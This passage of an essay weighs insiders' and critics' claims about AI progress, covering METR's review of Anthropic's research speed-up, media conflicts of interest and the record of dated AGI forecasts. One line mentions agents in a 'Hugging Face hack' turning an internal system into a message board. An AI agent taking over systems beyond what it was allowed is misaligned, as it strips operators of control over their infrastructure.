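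Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be what keeps progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also use the term more loosely than people who mean a runaway process. But a company that believed AI was accelerating its progress would struggle to explain the straight line in its own data, so the October figures deserve more weight than the interview.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

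Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think life might still change gradually even if the line continues, the skill generalises, and a company builds a system that everyone agrees is AGI. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations adopting those products and reorganising around them.

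People who expect AI to change work slowly cite electric power as their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals, banks and courts have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators insist on evidence. Scores on a benchmark can therefore rise from 20% to 90% in a year while the work it imitates barely changes. On this view, the scores really are rising, but the usual inference that upheaval will follow within months is wrong.

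Believers in recursive self-improvement have a good reply, which is that the AI industry doesn't need to wait for anyone. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, it has no regulator to persuade, and its product is software. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, think further training could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which would then most likely build even smarter systems. Those systems might find ways around the slow institutions, or make the delays irrelevant.

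How far this goes depends on the parts of research that AI can't hurry, such as waiting for an experiment to finish on a limited number of chips. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If 80% of research work goes ten times as fast and the rest stays at its old pace, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, research would go only five times as fast. A company that had doubled its pace could be on the way to a runaway process or well on its way to that limit of five, and its progress so far would look the same in either case.

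METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, a finding Mowshowitz stresses. This is only mild support for expecting a takeoff, because a slow part of the work becomes obvious only once everything around it is fast, and a twofold speed-up may not be enough to reveal it. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is strongest for the hospitals and factories it draws on and weakest for the few companies that build AI. Much of the best evidence about those companies is secret. METR, which saw such evidence at Anthropic, reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to put it together.

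## How much the word of insiders is worth

When companies keep their best evidence secret, everyone else has to rely on the word of people who have seen it. Insiders do know things the public doesn't, since AI companies let their staff use new models before anyone else and never release some of them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation.

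Insiders also have reasons to believe, or at least to say, that the technology is about to change everything. Many own shares or options. Executives have money to raise, and they choose which reporters to brief and what to show them. Insiders also work among people who mostly agree with them, and social talk can spread a belief without adding evidence for it. Read quotes Roose as saying, a few months before his AGI column, that twice in one month someone at a party had asked him whether he was "feeling the AGI".

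Read's objection is to the insiders' record, which he thinks has cost them their credibility on dates.

### Ten callers or one

A made-up example shows what Read's objection depends on. Suppose insiders would say "AGI within three years" 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. A reader who starts out thinking the chance is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, hears one insider say it. Then

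new odds = 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.375

which is a probability of about 27%. The statement is evidence, but weak evidence, because insiders would often have said the same thing anyway.

The weight of ten insiders making the same claim depends on how many separate sources of information they draw on. If each formed the opinion separately, the reader multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and reaches about 94%. But ten people who have all seen the same internal chart, or who all heard about it from the same colleague, may add little more than one.

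| Separate sources behind ten statements | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Klein's callers came from several kinds of workplace, so they probably had more than one source. But officials and outside researchers learn much of what they know about unreleased models from the companies, so ten callers are unlikely to have had ten separate sources. A reporter can learn more by asking each caller what they have seen themselves and what they heard from others.

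Read is in effect disputing the 60%. If insiders would say "within three years" in almost any year, the figure should be more like 85%. One statement would then raise the reader's estimate from 20% to only 21%, and ten independent statements would raise it to 31%.

The example also shows why reporters should look for insiders who disagree. Suppose every insider who doesn't say "within three years" says that AGI will take longer. Insiders would say that 10% of the time if AGI were that close and 40% of the time if it weren't, so hearing it lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that AGI is that close from 20% to about 6%. One such denial outweighs three confirmations. Google DeepMind's statement in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly was about pace and not about AGI, but it also deserves attention, because few people inside an AI company have much to gain by saying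 it.

### When the insiders were right

Insiders are more reliable about what they can already see. Someone who exaggerates what a new model does will look foolish when customers get it. If insiders would make such a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, hearing it once should raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 20% to 69%.

Mowshowitz gives the best reply to Read along these lines. When METR reported in November 2026 that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, he was surprised that so many outside researchers were surprised. People with access to the private data "were already shouting from the rooftops" that it pointed to short timelines, and he asks why outsiders hadn't taken this as the normal reaction to such data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in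 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more in the document that accompanied its Opus 5.5 model.

In another case, from April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff were getting about four times as much done with its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this would require AI help to be as valuable as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including time spent thinking and in meetings as well as coding. The post called this very unlikely.

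Seven months later the claim looked less strange. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra worked out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. If AI speeds up the search for better methods but not the growth in computing power, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast, and she takes two to three times as a reasonable range. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

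pace of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, going two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much, which she calls very uncertain.

That doesn't show that the fourfold figure was right in April. Cotra's estimate is for the autumn, when the models were better, and she did not see METR's unredacted report. But someone who dismissed Anthropic's claim in the spring as obvious hype would have found that hard to defend by November.

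An insider's claim is more useful to outsiders when it includes something they can count. Anthropic said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and found that every standard economic model he tried implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. The assumption is the weak point, since AI can easily write more lines than a job needs, but readers can see that the argument depends on it.

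Readers who distrust insiders need somebody better to trust, and outside forecasters have made the opposite mistake of underestimating progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

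All of these cases concern the present or the next few months. They are good evidence that people inside the companies can tell when their own work is speeding up, but much weaker evidence that those people can predict when AGI will arrive. Nobody has seen AGI, and Read's complaint was about predictions of its date.

### Feeling faster

Even first-hand reports can be sincere and wrong. In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR let experienced software developers use AI on some tasks and not on others. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it was making them faster. The result is too old to show how today's tools affect speed, but it still shows that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work.

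METR has been suspicious of such reports ever since. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided "little evidence" about the level of risk, because too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers.

Insiders' estimates also depend on what they are asked. In another survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Someone who finishes three times as many reports isn't three times as useful if nobody needed the extra ones. A company that wants to impress investors is likely to quote speed, so a reporter should ask about value as well.

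### METR inside Anthropic

One way round the problem is to let outsiders examine the secret evidence and report what they find. METR tried this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

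Most of the team agreed that the pace had doubled, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

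When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. So from the public numbers alone, a reader could reasonably believe either that progress had hardly accelerated, if they were sceptical, or that its pace had nearly tripled, if they were worried.

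METR was less sure about the cause. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The staff didn't agree on the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

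In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa warns against reading it as a twelvefold speed-up in the models' improvement, and he is right, but the polls are consistent with METR's estimate. By Cotra's formula, twelve times the labour makes discovery about 3.5 times as fast. If methods and computing power used to contribute equally to progress, the overall pace would be (1 + 3.5) / 2, or a little over twice what it was.

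Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company told METR that the redacted material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Cotra points out that the redactions removed METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause. METR had kept the right to tell readers when its findings depended on something hidden, and it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

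Anthropic's reason is plausible, and anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast should be glad that it isn't publishing instructions. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions, backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That could let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors, as long as nobody leaked it.

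### A claim that was too modest

METR's most revealing finding was a discrepancy between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

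Both versions can be true, but "less than two" and "about two" leave readers with different impressions, and METR thought "about two" would have told them more. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Critics who think AI companies always exaggerate would not have predicted that. A factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, if AI plausibly caused it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing,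 Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

The company had reason to make its progress sound fast to investors and slower in a safety report. A reporter who knows only that insiders have an interest can't tell which way it will skew a particular statement, but the private report could show this.

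METR has interests too. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and tokens to use them for free. In September Amodei publicly named METR as a suitable outside evaluator. METR needs the companies' permission to do this work, so it has a reason not to upset them. But it published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic just as the company was preparing to sell shares, and its team had begun by expecting little acceleration. Both facts make its conclusion more believable than the same conclusion from Anthropic would be, even though most of the data came from Anthropic.

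### Reporters with access, and hosts with shares

Journalists can get inside AI companies as well. StationLM's *Can Anthropic Control What It's Building?* (2026), a summary of an interview with the New Yorker writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus, describes his extensive reporting on Anthropic, where engineers were watching their own tools take over the coding they used to do by hand. A reporter can learn this sort of thing by visiting the office, but not from a press release. The company can't normally redact a magazine article, which gives a reporter one advantage over METR. But a reporter rarely gets eleven weeks with the internal data, and has to stay on good enough terms with the company to be let in again.

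Many insiders now skip reporters and talk on podcasts that other insiders run. Columbia Journalism Review described several such shows in December 2026. One is All-In, whose hosts questioned Coxon's motives. Another is The a16z Show, produced by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, is more interested in how the technology works. The agents in the Hugging Face hack had turned an internal system into a message board, which Patel compared to Philip II of Macedon assembling the army that his son would lead into Persia.

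The magazine complains that for years these shows treated AI as an unstoppable revolution and energy use, data centres and regulation as side issues. The complaint seems fair, but the magazine overlooks that the long interviews put executives' predictions on the record with a date. Marcus could accuse Amodei of shifting his forecast only because Amodei had made it at length to Patel in 2023.

The clearest case of an AI company buying a media outlet is OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a daily talk show, in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and called this "foundational to their credibility". According to the same announcement, TBPN would be part of OpenAI's strategy department, under Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, and the hosts would also help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the show.

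Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that Altman had invested in the first company of John Coogan, one of the hosts, and had known him for about 13 years. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the show "to go any easier on us". He may have meant it, and Coogan said on air that the hosts didn't need to run anything past anyone.

The money makes that hard to rely on. OpenAI didn't publish the price, but Columbia Journalism Review puts it above $100 million, more than 20 times the $5 million that TBPN expected from advertising in 2025. The show was to wind down its advertising after the sale, so OpenAI was presumably paying for the hosts' audience and skills. OpenAI also became the show's main source of income. Hosts who help a company with its marketing can't be disinterested when they cover it, however free they are to pick guests. Axios doubted whether OpenAI's competitors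 would still agree to appear.

### Everyone has something at stake

Newspapers and magazines have their own dealings with AI companies. The New York Times, which published Klein's interview and Roose's column, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. The Atlantic, where Roose now works, signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI in 2024, as did Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker. A publisher has a reason to stay friendly with a company that licenses its archive, and to portray a company it is suing as a thief. Yet the columns that critics found most credulous appeared in the Times while it was suing, so a publisher's interests are a poor guide to what its columnists will write.

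Tani (2026), in *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, reports friction at the magazine over "The Most Interesting Thing in AI", a podcast that its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, hosts. Readers may struggle to separate journalism from business when the person who runs the business also has a show about the AI industry.

Some reporters have personal ties to the companies they cover. Platformer's *Ethics policy* states that Newton and his partner, a software engineer at Anthropic, got engaged in February 2026. They share household expenses but keep their other finances separate. The partner doesn't pass on confidential information or act as a source. Newton emails a link to the disclosure to every new subscriber, and he says on his own website that Platformer has more than 200,000 weekly readers. Disclosure doesn't remove the tie, and the engagement strengthens it, but readers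 can take it into account when Newton writes about Anthropic. They can't do the same for an anonymous insider whose shareholdings nobody has mentioned.

Philanthropists pay for a growing amount of AI reporting. Transformer, a news site about AI, belongs to the Tarbell Center, where Hashim was grants director. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the main funder and says that funders have no editorial control. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists other donors to the centre, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Tarbell also pays the salaries of fellows who work in other newsrooms. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticises the fellowship, but also reports that NBC disclosed the Future of Life Institute's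 funding and that Tarbell says its fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy.

That assurance answers only part of the criticism. Donors can influence the news without changing any article, because paying for more reporters on a subject produces more stories about it. Whether that distorts the coverage depends on what the newsroom would have done without the money. If it would have had no AI reporter, it would most likely have published more rewritten press releases.

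Critics of the industry sell things too. Bender and Hanna have a book accusing it of a con, and Karpf has one called *Vaporware, Inc.* Read tells his readers that his newsletter depends on subscribers who pay $5 a month. The self-described Luddite who commented on his reply to Klein couldn't imagine paying for what chatbots do but was happy to pay for Read's work. A writer with customers like that has a reason to keep telling them that AI is overrated. But Read also told them in the same newsletter that he found the models extremely useful for transcribing audio. He had nothing to gain by admitting this, so a doubtful reader should probably trust that sentence most.

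## How predictions of AGI and reports of a stall have turned out

A speaker's motives matter much less once a prediction's deadline has passed, because anyone can compare the prediction with what happened. Optimists and sceptics should face the same test, in which the checker records the published wording, the date, the deadline and what would have counted as true before looking at the outcome. A claim without a deadline can never fail, so nobody deserves credit for making one that hasn't failed yet.

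### Two old stories

On 8 July 1958 the New York Times printed a wire-service story about the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The US Navy, which was funding the work, expected such a machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Reporters had only seen a large computer learn, after fifty attempts, to tell left from right.

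The grand prediction had no date, but the Navy also predicted, more modestly, that in about a year, for about $100,000, it would have a perceptron that could read and write. Rosenblatt's team demonstrated a working machine in 1960. It could learn to recognise simple shapes and letters but could not read, so the dated prediction failed. The story also said that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech, and neural networks can now do both, some sixty years later.

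On 20 November 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. This forecast was better than most of today's AGI forecasts because it set a window, November 1973 to November 1978, and listed abilities to check, but no such machine existed when the window closed.

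Minsky may never have made the prediction. He later insisted that *Life* had misquoted him, and Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier record the dispute in their histories of AI. Bender and Hanna, in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, argue that the field's founders made huge claims on little evidence to win military money. They quote a 1956 paper in which Minsky calls human beings "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". Someone who believed that would probably expect machines to match people eventually, but the sentence gives no date. The failed prediction can therefore be attributed to *Life*, but only perhaps to Minsky. *Life* was badly placed to return to the subject because it stopped weekly publication in December 1972 and came back as a monthly in October 1978, a month before the predicted period ended.

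### Ninety per cent of the code

The best-known dated forecast of the present boom is one Amodei made on 10 March 2025. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), he says he thinks AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which means by 10 September 2025 at the latest. He adds that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The second forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong because he says only that this "may" happen.

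Amodei immediately added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure. Business Insider's report, which Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reproduces, opened by saying that AI "and not software developers" could be writing all the code within a year. That opening kept the hedge "could" but suggested that programmers would have nothing to do.

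He also didn't say whose code he meant. Several organisations have since published figures, each for a different body of code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated Anthropic's share in October 2025, partly from private conversations with its employees, and Anthropic later published its own figure in *When AI builds itself*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's share, along with a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the company Sonar. The widest measure comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the code-sharing site's annual report. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives GitHub's count of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program.

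| Whose code | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lines merged into its programs | October 2025 | about 50% |
| The same | May 2026 | more than 80% |
| Google, new code | autumn 2025 | 50% |
| The same | April 2026 | 75% |
| Professionals surveyed by Sonar | 2025 | 42% on average, counting code AI "significantly assisted" |
| GitHub, pull requests an AI agent drafted first | March 2026 | 17% |
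| The same | September 2026 | more than 40% |

None of the figures here reaches 90% by September 2025, so the forecast failed on every interpretation that anyone has measured. At Anthropic, the most favourable case, the published share still hadn't clearly reached 90% eight months after the deadline. But the forecast was right about the direction, and the speed it predicted wasn't absurd. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code before the company released its programming tool in February 2025.

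Amodei has been slow to admit that his prediction was wrong. Redwood Research collects his later statements. In September 2025 he said AI was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all its code, and Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". News stories reported only the first answer. Redwood Research blames Amodei for this and not the journalists, which is generous to the journalists, since he qualified his claim moments later in the same conversation.

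How much should the miss count against him? Redwood Research reads his words as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of a miss. A common way to compare two forecasters is

credit in bits = log2(critic's chance of a miss / Amodei's chance of a miss)

A critic who had put the chance of a miss at 75% would gain log2(0.75 / 0.35), or about 1.1 bits, close to the "little over 1 bit" that Redwood Research's author claims. One bit doubles the odds that the critic is the better judge, which is useful evidence but not enough to settle a long argument.

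Journalists returned to this forecast more than to any other in the dispute. The Information did so in September 2025, when the six months were up. In October, Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) presented it alongside working engineers' doubts. The blog Daring Fireball had made a calendar entry for the anniversary, expecting to find the forecast laughable. On that date, it judged that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI might well be writing 90% or more of new code, because people were using it to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

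Under that explanation, AI's share of code can be high without any programmer losing work. If programmers write 100 lines, as they always have, and AI adds 900 that nobody would have bothered to write, AI's share is 90%. The GitHub figures fit this pattern. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Together with the shares in the table, these figures imply that people started about 90 million themselves in March and as many as 165 million in September.

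More code also doesn't mean proportionately more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools increased coding productivity, but output rose by less. With agents, checking slowed the work because reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

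In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. At Davos that month Amodei made another forecast, saying the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person, so the forecast looks unlikely to come true there. Because Amodei said "might", a miss would not strictly make this forecast wrong either.

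### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who became known for his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date on that essay might take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years.

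It isn't obvious how far the scenario was a prediction. The launch post on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Each added detail makes a story less likely to be entirely right. A story with 20 independent details, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of getting them all right. A wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the scenario, and a fair grader should look at the overall pace.

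In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of their scenario with what happened and concluded that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

| What the scenario predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, late 2025 | about $20 billion at OpenAI |
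| a $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| a lead of three to nine months over rivals | zero to two months |

The two authors marked their own work, but they didn't favour themselves on the main number. Seven of their 15 individual predictions were about computing power. They averaged by category so that these wouldn't dominate, and reported a pace below the 75% they would have got by averaging all 15 equally. They marked the story's descriptive passages less strictly, with verdicts such as "seems broadly accurate", though they admit that one of the passages they passed described things already true on the day of publication.

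At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it spreads over 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had revised the pace to about 75%. At that pace, the takeoff would run from around August 2027 to late 2028.

Their forecasts for the future moved much more than that. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. News outlets reported the change, with substantial errors according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, because programming agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5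 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again, but conceded "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons.

The largest shift came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without the AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

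Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. They calculate from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Under the most aggressive version of their model less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Either something very unlikely had happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high, and they mostly blame the model. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

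The group reports its changes of mind openly, in both directions, which is rare. But its central dates have moved by years and back again within twelve months, so it doesn't know the date to within a year, whatever its latest median is.

How accurate AI 2027 looks also depends on the measure used. Naam compared the scenario's path with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own employees' tasks. At 80% reliability, AI 2027 implied task lengths 111 times what OpenAI reported and 114 times what Google reported. Impossible requests and different ways of timing people may explain much of that gap, as they may for METR's chart. The scenario looks five months early by one measure and far too early by another, but its central events aren't due until 2027, so it hasn't been proved right or wrong yet.

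### Forecasts still waiting

It is also too early to judge Klein's forecast. He was repeating what people had told him, "We're about to get to artificial general intelligence", and the period they predicted doesn't begin until March 2027.

Amodei made a broader forecast at the same meeting as the one about code. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that in two, three or perhaps four years, models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the White House that same month that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's forecast therefore runs out in a few months, while Amodei's runs until March 2029.

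In 2023, Amodei forecast a model that could pass for a well-educated person for an hour. Marcus criticised the forecast, which he read as a prediction of AGI. Its deadline was August 2026, and it would now be hard to argue that the best models can't do what Amodei described. Taken literally, the forecast came true or nearly so, but AGI has not arrived.

When Patel interviewed Amodei again in 2026 and asked what had surprised him, Amodei said the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is nearly as large as a forecast of two to three years.

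### Reports of a stall

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of one another that making models bigger was improving them less than before. The Information reported that some OpenAI staff thought the company's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Others simplified this to "AI has hit a wall", and Altman replied on X that "there is no wall".

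The original reports were good journalism. OpenAI's own loss curve, published two years later, shows that its pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But pretraining was only one source of progress. The reporters had also written that companies were turning to models that reason before they answer, which the slogan about a wall left out. In December 2024, a month after the stories, OpenAI announced o3, which at its most expensive setting scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be hard for AI. GPT-4o had scored about 5%.

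Read's March 2025 remark that "evidence gathers that progress on improving capability is slowing" was vaguer and gave no measure or period. METR's chart showed progress speeding up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for task length at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes

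moves = 2^n − 1

so eight discs need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of middling difficulty. Past a certain point both kinds failed every time, and the reasoning models had begun to think less as the puzzles got harder. The Guardian's headline took up the paper's phrase "complete accuracy collapse", and Marcus asked whether this was a knockout blow for language models.

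Critics soon pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that a model can't write out 32,767 moves if the length of its answer is limited. Those objections don't explain every failure, since some models failed at around ten discs, where the answer would have fitted. The paper showed that the models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out a long, simple procedure without mistakes. It didn't predict how later models would do, and its results gave no basis for such a prediction.

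In August 2025 Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, citing a study by MIT's NANDA project. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed some 300 public projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated a tool built or adapted for a particular business, 20% had got as far as a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a measurable effect. By these figures, the 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot, and a quarter of those that ran one succeeded.

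Even read correctly, the study was about profits, not about whether AI was improving. It attributed the poor results to tools that didn't learn from feedback or fit the way people worked, and it found that employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used chatbots of their own. A more modest version of the finding has held up, since the firms Chen and Stratton studied also got less out of AI than the gains in individual tasks would suggest. But the figure circulated, amid disappointment with GPT-5, as evidence that a bubble was about to burst.

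OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, after Altman compared using it to talking with an expert who has a PhD. Many users found it colder than the model it replaced and not much smarter. Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Two weeks after the release, Greenblatt concluded more carefully that 2025 had brought no very large jump. He had thought models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. People who expected explosive progress therefore had reason to lower their estimates. But the trend in time horizons was running about 50% faster than its historical rate, and people were disappointed because they compared GPT-5 with its advertising.

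Newport's question got an answer within months. New models released in November changed how programmers worked, as his own survey of developers found. By January, Fortune, which had printed the 95% figure, was reporting that some engineers no longer wrote any code. Neither the survey nor the Fortune report was a correction, but a regular reader would have seen that the situation had changed.

### What came after

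The strongest evidence against a stall is in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Some 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to that month's Live Science article "Why would you ruin your career?". That proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved the same result without any force, as Terence Tao described in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity". Computers can check both proofs line by line.

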